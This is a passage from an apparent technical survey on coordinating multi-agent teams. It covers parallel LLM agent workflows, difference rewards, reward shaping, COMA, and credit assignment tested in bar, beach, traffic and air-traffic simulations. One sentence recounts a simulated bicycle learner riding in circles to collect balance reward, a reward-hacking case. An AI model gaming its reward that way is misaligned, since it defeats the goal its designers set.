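The chapters are long and mostly independent, so writing them in parallel should be about five times as fast. The appendices are short and must cite the exact names and numbers of theorems in every chapter, so aligning them with the chapters takes up much of the time saved. The climate reports must match figures from earlier analyses, and writing them in parallel would take longer than writing them one at a time.

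These estimates assume that the workers start with all the background they need. If each worker instead had to write 5,000 tokens of searches and notes to recover it, the parallel time for each stage would rise by only 5,000 tokens, because the workers do this simultaneously. The chapters would then take 21,500 tokens, still about four times as fast as one agent. The appendices would take 14,400 tokens, slower than one agent's 13,600.

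A team can finish much sooner than a single agent while wasting a great deal of work. If six workers each spend 5,000 tokens re-exploring, they repeat 30,000 tokens of effort. Including alignment, the chapters take 116,500 tokens in total, 39% more than the single agent's 84,000. Whether the faster finish is worth the extra work depends on how much the user values time compared with computing costs, and the rule includes only time.

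The rule also depends on estimates that can be badly wrong. SquidAgent runs a stage in parallel only if the estimated ratio exceeds a safety margin of 1.9. Lin and colleagues tested different margins on the textbook job while keeping its plan and estimates fixed. With margins of 1.8 or less, the system wrote the appendices in parallel and produced 34 to 41 words per second. With margins of 2.0 or more, it wrote them one at a time and produced 45 to 51. The estimated ratio in that test must therefore have been between 1.8 and 2.0, higher than the 1.45 in the table. By that estimate, parallel work would nearly halve the time for the stage, but it slowed the job down. Lin and colleagues chose 1.9 based on this test, so the system's good result on the textbook partly reflects tuning on that job.

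### How much re-exploration costs in practice

Lin and colleagues compared SquidAgent with seven other systems on nine writing and programming jobs, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 throughout. SquidAgent took 483 seconds on average, while Claude Code, an ordinary single agent, took 1,232. The two delivered about the same number of words, and Claude Opus 4.6 rated their quality similarly, at 98.2% and 97.1%.

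To estimate the effect of inherited context, Lin and colleagues reran four of the jobs without giving the workers a copy of the orchestrator's conversation. Average output fell 28%, from 42.9 to 30.9 words per second, but still exceeded the 22.4 that Claude Code averaged on the same jobs. Re-exploration therefore slowed the work substantially, but in these cases it did not cancel the benefit of working in parallel. They did not count how much background the workers recovered twice, so the loss of speed is the test's only measure of re-exploration.

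Words per second can also be a misleading measure of useful work, because a repeated paragraph counts as much as a new one. Using this measure also affects the claim that parallel teams often run slower than a single agent. Flow, one of the parallel systems compared, produced 13.4 words per second against Claude Code's 17.2. But Flow finished sooner than Claude Code, in 897 seconds on average, and delivered a little over half as many words. Its quality score was 81.2%, so it was quicker partly because its work was less complete.

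Newer models may need fewer tokens for this overhead. Alignment should take fewer with a model like Sonnet 5, which coped with shared files in Anthropic's fantasy-game swarms. Re-exploration may change less, since even a capable worker has to find the background it starts without. The token estimates leave out the time that tools and searches take, which could be a large part of re-exploration in research jobs.

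Giving every worker the same background also makes their choices more alike. Huang and colleagues found more overlap when workers could see the whole request, whereas Lin and colleagues found that workers were faster when they inherited the whole conversation. The difference may lie in how firmly each system divided the work. Lin's system, SquidAgent, assigns each worker its own files and forbids it to write any others, while Huang's coffee-shop workers had only a description of their part. Neither study tested this explanation, and one measured overlap while the other measured speed. If it is right, agents can share background safely as long as something else, such as a list of files, keeps their tasks apart.

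## Rewarding each helper for the difference it makes

In the four-need example, a helper that joins three others at A receives 10 for serving a need that they would have served without it. A *difference reward* pays a helper only for what its presence adds. It is the group's result minus the result the group would have had without that helper:

D<sub>i</sub> = G(z) − G(z<sub>−i</sub>).

Here z records what every helper did, and z<sub>−i</sub> is the same record after removing helper i or switching it to a fixed *default action*. (D<sub>i</sub> is a reward, while D without a subscript is still the fourth need.)

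*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) called this the *wonderful life utility*, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have become if he had never been born. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer worked at NASA and wanted a way to run large systems with little central control. One of their tests was a version of Arthur's bar problem.

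The comparison deliberately removes one helper and keeps everyone else's actions fixed, which is artificial but avoids having to work out how the others would have reacted. If a lone helper at A had been absent, another might have gone there instead, but the lone helper still gets credit for the full 10.

### Three ways to pay a helper

Suppose three of the four helpers are at A. The table shows what the fourth would receive for each choice under three pay rules:

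| Choice | Full value of the need | G | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 16 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 14 | 4 |

If the helper receives the full value of its need, A is its best choice. Under the other two rules, B is its best choice and A is its worst. The last two columns differ by 10 in every row because the other three helpers achieve a G of 10 on their own.

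When all four helpers are at A, each has a difference reward of 0, since the other three would still serve A without it. This gives each helper a reason to leave, though it can seem unfair to those who did real work. With one helper at each need, the rewards are 10, 6, 5 and 4, the full values of the needs, because no other helper is serving them. Splitting a need's value equally among its helpers would also make A less attractive to a crowd, but it can still leave needs unserved.

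### Why a helper cannot gain at the group's expense

Suppose helper i considers switching from action a to action b while the others' actions stay fixed. The term G(z<sub>−i</sub>) contains nothing that helper i chose, so it is the same in both cases and cancels:

D<sub>i</sub>(b) − D<sub>i</sub>(a) = [G(b) − G(z<sub>−i</sub>)] − [G(a) − G(z<sub>−i</sub>)] = G(b) − G(a).

The switch therefore raises the helper's reward exactly when it raises G, and by the same amount. Wolpert and colleagues call a reward with this property *factored*, and many later researchers call it *aligned*. Rewarding each helper with the full value of its need isn't aligned, because a helper that leaves B for an already crowded A raises its reward from 6 to 10 but lowers G by 6.

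### Less noise from the other helpers

Giving every helper G as its reward is also aligned, and it doesn't require anyone to calculate what would have happened otherwise. But it can mislead helpers that learn by *reinforcement learning*, which means trying actions and gradually favouring those that brought higher rewards. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (Malialis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2016) explains that a helper rewarded with G may receive a high reward for a bad choice because the others chose well, or a low one for a good choice because they chose badly.

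This gets worse as the group grows. Take the earlier case of a hundred helpers and a hundred needs, each worth about 1, and suppose 99 of the helpers choose at random. Their choices make G vary from round to round with a standard deviation of about 3.1, but the remaining helper can change G by at most 1. That helper's difference reward is 1 if it is alone at its need and 0 otherwise, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The average gap between any two choices is the same under both rewards, but because G varies more, the helper would need roughly forty times as many rounds with G to compare two needs equally well.

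Wolpert and colleagues call the corresponding property *learnability*, which is how strongly a reward responds to the helper's own actions divided by how strongly it responds to everyone else's. In a bar problem with 168 agents, they estimated that the difference reward was about 11 times as learnable as G.

Some noise remains, because the others' choices determine whether a helper is alone at its need. The advantage can also be small in a small group. In the four-need example, if the other three helpers choose at random, a helper rewarded with G needs only about 25% more rounds to compare A with D than one rewarded for the difference it makes.

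### When all the helpers move at once

The proof of alignment assumes that only one helper moves. Suppose all four are at A, and each sees that it would earn 6 by moving to B while the others stay. If they all move at once, G falls from 10 to 6. Each now sees that A is empty and worth 10, so they all go back. They can alternate between A and B forever, even though each move would have raised G if only one helper had made it.

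If they move one at a time instead, the first goes to B, the second to C and the third to D, and G rises from 10 to 16, then 21, then 25. Under full-value rewards, the helpers went through the same arrangements in reverse and all ended up at A.

Under difference rewards, helpers always settle if they move one at a time and each move increases the mover's reward. Each such move raises G by as much as it raises the mover's reward, so G serves as the potential in Rosenthal's proof.

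Random hesitation also helps when helpers can't take turns, because the reward itself doesn't make identical helpers act differently. If each of the four helpers at A tosses a coin and moves to B only on heads, there is a 14 in 16 chance that some move and some stay, which gives a G of 16. Counting the cases where all or none move, G averages 15. The bar-goers in the experiments by Wolpert and colleagues were similarly protected because they chose nights partly at random and adjusted their estimates of each night gradually.

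Wolpert and colleagues note that their definition of alignment doesn't cover changes by several agents at once. When several helpers move together, every helper's difference reward can rise while G falls. If there are only two helpers, both at A, each earns 0 and G is 10. If one moves to C and the other to D, they earn 5 and 4, but G drops to 9. Difference rewards are therefore a guide for individual choices, and their sum doesn't measure how well the group is doing.

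The helpers may also settle on an arrangement that isn't the best one. Suppose a fifth need, E, is worth 20, but only if two helpers serve it together. If A, B, C and D have one helper each, a helper that moves to E alone adds nothing there and leaves its old need unserved, so nobody moves. G stays at 25, although it would be 36 if the helpers at C and D both moved to E. In general, aligned rewards guarantee only that no single helper can improve on the final arrangement.

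### Choosing the default action

A designer can imagine the helper taking a fixed default action instead of being absent. Any such default keeps the reward aligned, because the subtracted term still doesn't depend on what the helper chose. But the choice of default affects the size of the reward, how much noise the subtraction removes and what information is needed to calculate the reward.

Suppose the default is to serve A. With one helper at each need, the rewards become 0, 6, 5 and 4. The helper at A earns nothing because it is already taking the default action. It still has no reason to leave, since moving to B would earn it −10. But an operator who used these rewards to decide which helper to dismiss would pick the one serving the most valuable need. A difference reward is useful for comparing one helper's options, but comparisons between helpers depend heavily on the default.

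In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer compared three defaults in a bar problem with 60 agents that attended between one and six nights a week: staying home, attending every night, and an "average" action that spread an agent's visits evenly over the week. Under the average action, an agent that attended one night counted as one-seventh of a visitor each night. This default worked well in every version of the problem. Attending every night worked poorly when agents attended only a few nights, presumably because it was so unlike anything they did. Staying home worked nearly as well as the average when agents attended few nights, and it required much less information. With staying home as the default, an agent that attends one night needs only that night's attendance, while the average requires the attendance on all seven.

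A related reward, the *aristocrat utility*, avoids choosing a single default. It subtracts from G the average G over all the helper's possible actions, weighted by how likely the helper is to take each one. In the table above, the average is 13.75 for a helper that is equally likely to choose each of the four needs, so its reward would be −3.75 for choosing A and 2.25 for choosing B. Choices that are better than average earn a positive reward and worse ones earn a negative reward, but the reward depends on the helper's current probabilities of taking each action, which change as it learns.

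### What a helper has to know

In the four-need example, a helper can calculate its difference reward without knowing G. It receives the value of its need if it is alone there and 0 if another helper is there too. Malialis and colleagues describe the same shortcut for crowding problems generally, where the helper only has to recalculate the payoff of its own resource with one fewer user. A difference reward can also be negative, which penalises helpers who get in the way. In the bar problem studied by Wolpert and colleagues, the total enjoyment on a night with x visitors is x × e<sup>−x/6</sup>, which peaks at six visitors. The thirteenth visitor changes the total from 1.62 to 1.49 and so earns −0.13.

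In most other tasks, to calculate a helper's reward, someone must either know the formula for G and what every helper did, or rerun a simulation without that helper. Each helper requires its own rerun, so larger groups take more computation, and many real situations can't be replayed.

In *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues (2016) proposed a way for each helper to estimate the difference it makes. After every round, each helper receives the value of G. It keeps a record of how G tends to depend on its own situation and action, and uses that record to guess what G would have been under its default action. It then subtracts the guess from the actual G.

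Using these estimates requires no more information than rewarding everyone with G, but it loses the guarantee of alignment. Colby and colleagues tested the estimates on simulated rovers in a million random situations. The estimates pointed in the same direction as the real change in G 94% of the time with ten rovers, but only 78% of the time with a hundred. They also don't account for what the other helpers did in that round, so they can't cancel the resulting noise as an exact difference reward does. The estimates become more reliable as the other helpers' behavior becomes more regular.

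### Adding hints about where to go

A difference reward doesn't tell a helper where the unserved needs are, so a designer may want to add hints, but careless hints can backfire. In one experiment with a simulated bicycle, researchers rewarded a learning program for each moment it stayed balanced, and it rode in circles instead of riding to its destination.

*Potential-based reward shaping* avoids this problem. The designer gives each situation s a score Φ(s) for how promising it looks, and a helper that moves from s to s′ receives an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount the helper applies to later rewards. If γ is 1, a helper loses on leaving a promising situation whatever it gained by entering, so going in circles earns no extra reward. Φ is unrelated to Rosenthal's potential.

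*Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) combines the two ideas in two ways. DRiP adds the hints to the difference reward and has the same stable patterns as difference rewards alone. CaP gives every helper G and uses the value of G without that helper as the score Φ, so the designer doesn't have to invent any hints. It has the same stable patterns as giving every helper G alone.

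These patterns can differ. Devlin and colleagues note that difference rewards must change the stable patterns in some tasks. This doesn't contradict the proof of alignment, which concerns a single choice. In a task with many steps, a helper's early actions can influence what the others do later, so the subtracted term can depend on the helper's own choices.

Agents learned faster with DRiP than with any other reward tested, but its advantage depended on the hints. In a beach-crowding problem with a hundred agents, they settled 23.8 times as fast as with plain difference rewards. The hint there told each agent which section of the beach to visit, based on its number, so the designer had already done much of the spreading out. A vaguer hint also helped in a task where four agents looked for four points of interest and only the best observation of each point counted. Telling the agents to move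 away from the centre, where they all started, improved the result by up to 196%.

### COMA and later methods

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, brought difference rewards into *deep reinforcement learning*, which trains neural networks by trial and error. Their method, COMA, trains a network called a *critic* to predict the total future reward, Q, from the current situation and everyone's actions. A helper's learning signal for an action is then

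Q(its actual action) − the average Q over its possible actions,

with the other helpers' actions held fixed and the average weighted by the helper's current probabilities. This has the same form as the aristocrat utility, but the critic replaces the simulator. The helpers need the critic only during training and afterwards act on what each can observe for itself.

Subtracting the average reduces noise without biasing what COMA learns, even though the average depends on the helper's changing habits. The method raises or lowers the probability of each action in proportion to its signal. Subtracting the same number from every action's signal pushes all the probabilities in the same direction, but they must still add up to 1, so the pushes cancel on average.

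Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft. Three to five units fought as a team, and each saw only its surroundings. The researchers compared COMA with a version that subtracted the expected value of the overall situation instead of a separate average for each helper. COMA's win rate was 4 to 10 percentage points higher in the four scenarios, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped in some of them.

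COMA depends on an accurate critic, which is hard to train. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, point out that the critic learns partly from its own predictions, which keep changing, and that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of helpers. Their method, Dr.Reinforce, calculates the difference from the immediate reward instead of predicted future rewards. If nobody knows the formula for that reward, a network can learn it from examples, which is easier than training the critic because the right answers don't change during training.

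Several later methods have outperformed COMA. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared eleven methods on cooperative tasks and found COMA among the weakest overall. Two of the most consistent, MAPPO and MAA2C, reward every helper with G and use a critic to reduce noise, but don't calculate what each helper added. COMA's weak results may reflect the difficulty of training its critic more than a fault in difference rewards, since the comparison didn't include methods with exact difference rewards.

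### Language-model teams

Researchers have recently revived the idea for training teams of language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys methods for assigning credit when training language models, and only six of the 69 papers it covers concern multi-agent teams.

In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents on mathematics problems. In each pair, a Thinker wrote out some reasoning and a Solver gave the answer. The Thinker's reward was the score of the pair's answer minus the score of an answer the Solver gave alone. If the Solver would have been right anyway, the Thinker earned nothing. The Solver's reward could not be calculated the same way, because removing the Solver would leave no answer to score.

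Compared with giving both agents the same reward, the method modestly improved accuracy on the MATH500 test, by 1 to 2.2 percentage points across four small models. On AMC23, a smaller set of competition problems, its effect ranged from a 15-point gain to a 12.5-point loss. The method also used extra computation to score the Solver's separate answers, so the comparison somewhat favours it.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out a problem in *The Trace Is the State*: removing an agent from such a team also changes the other agents' work, because they read its messages. Their method, C3, returns to a saved record of the team's run, replaces one message with another that the same agent could have written, and lets the rest of the team continue from there. The message's credit is the average result it leads to minus the average for the alternatives.

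In a two-agent test, C3 ranked alternative messages using four reruns of each. Its ranking correlated at 0.69 with a more careful ranking based on sixteen reruns, compared with 0.29 for a trained critic's ranking. Two sixteen-rerun rankings correlated at only 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the best possible score.

C3 works only if the saved record contains everything that affects the rest of the run. Agents that edit shared files or search the web would need a way to restore those files and pages to their earlier state. Reruns also take a lot of compute, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the amount grows with the length of the run and the number of messages. If a team makes five decisions and the budget allows eight reruns in total, it can't try even two alternatives at each decision.

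Both experiments gave the agents fixed roles, such as planning a solution or writing it out. They show that difference rewards can be calculated for language models. But the agents never had to choose among several needs, so it is still untested whether this training would stop them from all choosing A.

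## Difference rewards tested on crowding and air traffic

The main tests of whether difference rewards spread agents out use much simpler learners than language models. A typical agent keeps a short table of how much reward each option has brought and usually picks the one with the highest entry. It doesn't model the other agents or communicate with them.

### A bar with seven nights

Wolpert and colleagues extended Arthur's bar problem to a whole week. Each week, every one of 168 agents must attend on one of seven nights. The total enjoyment on a night with x visitors follows the curve given earlier, x × e<sup>−x/6</sup>. It peaks at 2.21 with six visitors, falls to 0.44 with 24 and is practically zero with 100. At six visitors a night, the week has room for 42 people, a quarter of the agents. G is the total enjoyment summed over the seven nights.

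The experiment compared difference rewards with two other rewards, G given to every agent and an equal-share reward, which divides a night's enjoyment equally among its visitors.

| Reward | G in week 2,000 | Weeks to reach the best pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 13.05 | About 200 |
| G | 6.01 | 6,500 |
| Equal share | 3.25 | Never; results got worse over time |

Under the equal-share rule, a visitor earns e<sup>−x/6</sup>, which is highest on the emptiest night. Agents therefore keep moving to emptier nights until each of the seven has about 24 visitors. An even spread was the best outcome in the four-need example, but here it spoils every night because there are four times as many agents as places.

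With difference rewards, six agents attended on each of six nights and the other 132 all went on the seventh. This pattern is stable because an agent that moved from the crowded night to one of the others would lower that night's enjoyment from 2.21 to 2.18 and receive a reward of −0.03. An agent that stays receives about 0, since one visitor more or less barely changes the crowded night's enjoyment.

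The crowd also builds up by itself, because the harm done by one more visitor is greatest at around 12 visitors and shrinks after that. If every night has 24 visitors, an agent that stays put earns −0.058, while one that moves to another night and becomes its 25th visitor earns −0.052. Each agent that joins the fuller night then reduces the harm the next one does by joining.

G also led to the best pattern eventually, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the 200 weeks the difference reward needed. In an easier version, where the enjoyment of only one night counted, G took five times as long as the difference reward. 6,500 weeks is 125 years. Even 200 weeks is nearly four years, and helpers working on a single job don't get to repeat the same choice 200 times.

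*Approximating Difference Evaluations with Local Information* (Colby, Curran and Tumer, 2015) tested a larger version with 1,000 agents and ten nights, where each night had room for ten agents. After 500,000 rounds, agents with difference rewards did almost ten times as well as agents with G. The ratio is that high because such a large group did so badly with G, and it doesn't show how close the difference reward came to the best possible result.

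They also tried an approximation in which each agent subtracts its own running average of G for a default choice. Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues tested essentially the same approximation on rovers a year later. In the bar problem, agents using the approximation learned much more slowly than agents with exact difference rewards but ended up doing nearly as well.

It isn't obvious why the approximation worked. If the default never changes, the number an agent subtracts changes only slowly, and subtracting nearly the same number from every reward can't make one night look better than another. Perhaps G rises as the whole group learns, which makes recently tried nights look better than those an agent last tried long ago. Subtracting the average would remove some of that drift. The two-page paper doesn't test this explanation.

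### Beaches and traffic lanes

The beach problem uses the same reward curve but restricts how agents move. In the standard version, 100 tourists start spread evenly along a beach with six sections, and each section is best with six people. In each of five steps, a tourist can stay or move to a neighbouring section. The highest possible G is 11.04.

Malialis and colleagues used this problem to test *resource abstraction*, an alternative to difference rewards. The designer sorts the sections into groups. A tourist in a section that is at or below capacity receives that section's total enjoyment. If the section is over capacity, the tourist instead receives a penalty that treats the whole group as one large section:

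−X × e<sup>−X/C</sup>,

where X is the number of tourists in the group and C is the group's combined capacity.

Suppose the six sections form groups of one, two and three, and all are full. If one more tourist arrives, the penalty is 2.2 in the group of one, 4.4 in the group of two and 6.6 in the group of three. The surplus tourists therefore do best to go to the section that forms its own group. As the crowd there grows, the penalty shrinks to almost zero at 70 people. Nobody in the crowd gains by moving to a full section elsewhere.

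*Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rădulescu, Vrancx and Nowé, 2017) gave this explanation and pointed out that, because the smallest group attracts the surplus, the designer has to know the best pattern in advance and choose groups that produce it. In the paper's own beach experiment, every grouping that included a single-section group did as well as any method tested. Two groups of three did worst among the groupings, but still better than giving every agent G.

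The two teams disagree about how well difference rewards do in the beach problem. Malialis and colleagues found that every grouping beat difference rewards, which levelled off at a G of around 8. Difference rewards caught up only when the tourists had 15 or more steps to settle. Rădulescu and colleagues repeated the five-step test and found that difference rewards were among the best methods.

They also reported an error in the formula that Malialis and colleagues gave for the difference reward. For a section with x tourists, it subtracted x × e<sup>−(x−1)/6</sup> instead of (x − 1) × e<sup>−(x−1)/6</sup>. The incorrect reward is always negative and is lowest in a section with six tourists, so it would drive agents away from the best-filled sections and make them unlikely to reach a G of 8. One version of the 2016 paper also prints the correct formula and still reports that difference rewards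 fell short, so the error may have been only in the printed formula. In that case, the disagreement remains unexplained.

Malialis and colleagues also tested 1,000 tourists on 20 sections, each with room for 18. Resource abstraction came close to the best possible G when the tourists had ten or twenty steps, and difference rewards did considerably worse. The unexplained disagreement in the same paper makes this comparison less convincing.

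In the traffic-lane problem, a lane keeps its full value up to its capacity, even if it is nearly empty. Above capacity, its value falls exponentially. The nine lanes have a total capacity of 609 and weights of 1, 5 or 10, which represent drivers' preferences. With 500 cars, G is highest whenever no lane is over capacity. Resource abstraction reached that maximum. Difference rewards did somewhat less well, but far better than using G as the reward or basing the reward on the agent's own lane.

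Partway through the same experiments, simulated accidents halved the capacity of two lanes and changed which lanes drivers preferred. Agents with difference rewards lost only a little performance, and agents with resource abstraction recovered completely. Agents rewarded with the value of their own lane never returned to their earlier performance. In a separate test, a quarter of the drivers never changed lanes, which made little difference to any of the methods.

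Resource abstraction works less well when resources overlap. Rădulescu and colleagues simulated 50 cars choosing among three routes between the same two points, with some roads shared between routes. Each road worked best with five cars. None of the groupings they tried reached the highest possible G of 5.22, and one did worse than rewarding every car with G. Difference rewards reached the maximum. In the best pattern, no road carried exactly five cars, so no grouping could produce it by overcrowding some roads and putting five cars on each of the others.

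When Rădulescu and colleagues switched to the traffic-lane curve and made two roads more valuable, the grouping that had done worst became one of the best, because it happened to overcrowd the route that was now best to overcrowd. Difference rewards reached the maximum again without anyone having to work out which route to overcrowd.

### If the resources were people

Rădulescu and colleagues note that when there are more agents than places, the best outcome in the beach and traffic-lane problems comes from overcrowding one resource and keeping the rest at capacity. On the standard beach, this puts 70 tourists in one section and six in each of the others. With 1,000 cars on nine lanes, 558 use a lane with room for 167, because that lane has the lowest weight and overcrowding it does the least harm.

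Suppose the six beach sections were six people in need and the tourists were helpers. Five people would get six helpers each and receive the full benefit of 2.21. The sixth would get 70 helpers, who would obstruct one another so much that the benefit would fall to about 0.0006. That person would be hardly better off than with no help, even though coverage would look complete because everyone had at least one helper.

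Dividing the helpers as evenly as possible would give each person 16 or 17 of them and a benefit of at least 1.0, but G would be 6.22, or 56% of its best value. Someone who cares most about the worst-off person might still prefer this split. A difference reward based on the plain sum would lead helpers away from it, because it rewards them for increasing the total, however unequal the benefits are. To prevent that, the designer would have to include fairness in G.

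Abandoning one person is best only because of two assumptions, one of which is that every helper has to go somewhere. If the 64 surplus helpers could do nothing, all six people would get the full benefit and G would be 13.24. Difference rewards would encourage the surplus helpers to stay idle, since an idle helper earns 0 and one who joins a person with six helpers already earns −0.03. Letting agents stay idle may therefore do more good than distributing them better.

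The other assumption is that too much help can reduce the benefit to zero but can't make it negative, so sending more helpers to someone who already has too many for their help to be of any use does no further harm. If each extra helper did more harm than the last, for example by taking up a sick person's time and energy, sending all the surplus helpers to one person would be the worst choice, and spreading them out would give a higher G.

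The exact curve is a modelling convenience for a beach, but when agents are helping people it would determine who goes without help, and nobody would know its shape beforehand. In all of these tests, the researchers wrote the formula for G themselves, so agents could calculate exact difference rewards from it.

### Drivers with preferences of their own

Agents in these problems pursue only the reward the designer gives them, but people, or AI agents acting for different people, may have their own aims. *Aligning social welfare and agent preferences to alleviate traffic congestion* (Tumer, Welch and Agogino, 2008) studied drivers who choose when to set out and each want to arrive at a particular time. Drivers are less satisfied the further they arrive from that time, and one version of G is the sum of all drivers' satisfaction.

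If too many drivers are on the road in one time slot, some remain there into the next. Crowding also slows the traffic. When 300 drivers use a slot with a capacity of 250, only about 205 reach their destination and the other 95 stay on the road. With 500 drivers, only about 91 get through.

Calculating the exact difference reward would require knowing how the whole jam would have developed without a particular driver, so the researchers used an estimate. It starts with the driver's own satisfaction and subtracts an amount for every extra slot the driver spends on the road, to represent the satisfaction lost by those held up behind. Drivers who followed this modified goal were more satisfied, by their own original measure, than drivers who pursued their satisfaction directly.

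In *Coordinating actions in congestion games*, Tumer and Proper (2013) report the same result in two types of congestion game. They also find that performance declines gradually as more agents go back to pursuing their own goals. But the improvement is an average. It doesn't show that every driver gains, or that a driver who expects the others to cooperate would want to cooperate too.

### Spacing out aircraft

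Air traffic controllers manage the sky in sectors, each with a limit on how many aircraft it can hold. In *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, Tumer and Agogino (2007) used difference rewards to keep sectors within their limits. They tested the method on FACET, a NASA simulator that the US Federal Aviation Administration also uses.

Tumer and Agogino assigned agents to *fixes*, the fixed points that make up a flight plan, rather than to aircraft. More than 40,000 flights cross the United States on a typical day, and an agent for each aircraft would have had too little experience to learn from. A fix stays in place, so its agent can see how the same action works out in repeated simulations. Controllers could also switch on agents only around a trouble spot and use them within existing procedures.

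Each agent sets the spacing, in miles, between aircraft approaching its fix. A larger spacing lets fewer aircraft through, which relieves the sectors beyond the fix but delays the aircraft behind it. The agents can duplicate effort even though they don't choose which sector to help the way the tourists choose a section of beach. If several agents slow traffic heading for the same sector, the last ones may add delay without relieving much more congestion.

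G combines the two costs:

G = −[(1 − α) × delay + α × congestion].

The delay penalty counts aircraft still in a sector after a set time and weights them by how late they are. The congestion penalty applies to sectors at or over their limit. Each additional aircraft multiplies it by about 1.35, so ten more make it about 20 times as large. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much congestion matters compared with delay, and the main tests used 0.5.

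When G counted only congestion, every method set spacings so large that no traffic got through. Tumer and Agogino acknowledge that G also leaves out fairness between airlines. A difference reward can't correct such omissions, because it steers agents towards whatever G measures.

### Avoiding extra simulations

With 20 agents, exact difference rewards required 21 simulator runs in every round of learning. Tumer and Agogino found a faster method by splitting the calculation of G into two steps. The simulator takes seconds to count the aircraft in each sector, but turning those counts into penalties takes only microseconds.

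Each agent therefore estimates how its choice changed the counts and then applies the penalty formula. Suppose a sector with room for 20 aircraft holds 25. In the agent's records, the sector averages 24 aircraft when the agent uses its current spacing and 22 across all the spacings it has tried. The agent infers that its choice added two aircraft and that the sector would otherwise have held 23. With the constants used in the tests, the congestion penalty at that moment is 224 for 25 aircraft and 123 for 23, so the choice increased the penalty by 101.

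This estimate assumes that agents choose independently and that their effects on the counts add up, which is roughly true if each aircraft passes through only one agent's area. Unlike the approximation in the bar problem, it uses the actual counts in each round, so it accounts for what the other agents did. But it requires knowing the penalty formula. A second version compares the current spacing with a fixed default spacing instead of the overall average.

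The main test simulated 300 aircraft over four hours, with 200 passing through one congested area and 100 through another. The table shows results for 20 agents, averaged over 30 trials. Values of G closer to zero are better. Random search, which Tumer and Agogino describe as a current industry approach, tries random spacings and keeps the best.

| Method | Rounds | Simulator runs | G |
|---|---|---|---|
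| Exact difference reward | 2,100 | 44,100 | −219.9 |
| Estimate using the overall average | 2,100 | 2,100 | −232.5 |
| Estimate using a fixed default | 2,100 | 2,100 | −234.4 |
| Exact difference reward | 100 | 2,100 | −277.0 |
| G as the reward | 2,100 | 2,100 | −412.6 |
| Random search | 2,100 | 2,100 | −639.0 |

With the same number of simulator runs, the better estimate reduced the combined penalty by 44% compared with using G as the reward and by 64% compared with random search. These differences are far too large to be due to chance. The estimates also beat the exact difference reward when both had 2,100 runs, because the exact method used up its runs after 100 rounds. Early in learning, however, the estimates were no better than G because the agents had too few records to estimate from.

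The abstract describes the gains as reductions in congestion of up to 45% and 67%, but they are gains in G, which also includes delay, so a 45% gain doesn't mean that 45% fewer sectors were overcrowded. Random search is a weak baseline because it learns nothing from one attempt to the next. The comparison with agents rewarded by G is more informative because those agents learned in the same way and differed only in their reward.

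### Larger simulations and later work

Difference rewards also help agents that don't learn from a table. In *Evolving Distributed Agents for Managing Air Traffic*, Agogino and Tumer used an evolutionary method, which keeps the most successful agents and varies them, in a scenario of the same size. Agents that evolved with difference rewards did 30% better than those that evolved with G.

A real aircraft may pass through several fixes, so the effects of different agents don't simply add up. In *Regulating Air Traffic Flow with Coupled Agents*, Agogino and Tumer (2008) developed a method that accounts for these interactions and performed up to 20% better than methods that ignored them.

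*Distributed Coordination of Agents For Air Traffic Flow Management* describes a much larger simulation, with over 35,000 agents and 14 hours of traffic across the United States. A simple scheduling program dealt with congestion while the agents learned to reduce delays. Dividing the agents into partitions cut the computing time by a factor of up to 1,000. The combined system did 30% better than the scheduler alone. That figure measures the benefit of adding learning agents, so it isn't comparable with the 2007 advantage of difference rewards over G.

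Tumer and Agogino tested their 2007 method in a simulator with artificial flight plans, though they called it ready to deploy. Later researchers divided up the problem in other ways. In *Resolving Congestions in the Air Traffic Management Domain via Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Kravaris, Spatharis and colleagues (2019) made the flights themselves the agents and had them choose ground delays before the day of travel. In *Decentralized autonomous traffic management through corridor networks*, Aloor, Govada and Balakrishnan (2026) applied multi-agent learning to corridors that planners have proposed for dense autonomous air traffic, where they expect central control to be insufficient.

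## When help is overdetermined and every helper's credit is zero

When all four helpers serve A, G is 10 but each helper's difference reward is 0. Such help is *overdetermined*, meaning that more helpers gave it than the need required, so removing any one of them would leave G at 10. The four credits add up to 0, although together the helpers achieved something worth 10.

Whether zero is the right credit depends on what the credit is used for. A helper deciding where to go next should treat its work at A as worth nothing, since it could raise G by moving to B. But zero credit for every helper doesn't mean that nobody served A. If an operator dismissed every helper whose credit is 0, all four would leave and G would drop from 10 to 0. The operator would do better to dismiss one helper at a time and recalculate the credits, because once three have gone, the last one has a credit of 10.

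### Parfit's rescue missions

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) examined both uses of credit in *Reasons and Persons*. In his First Rescue Mission, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and a lift will bring them up if four people stand on a platform. Three people are on their way. A fourth rescuer could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people single-handedly. If she goes elsewhere, a fifth person will take her place.

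If the fifth rescuer joins the other four at the platform, the group saves 100 people. If she goes elsewhere, it saves 110, because the four can save the hundred without her and she can save 10 more. Crediting each rescuer at the platform with an equal share of the hundred lives would give her 20, which is more than 10. She would then seem to do more good by joining, but ten people would die needlessly.

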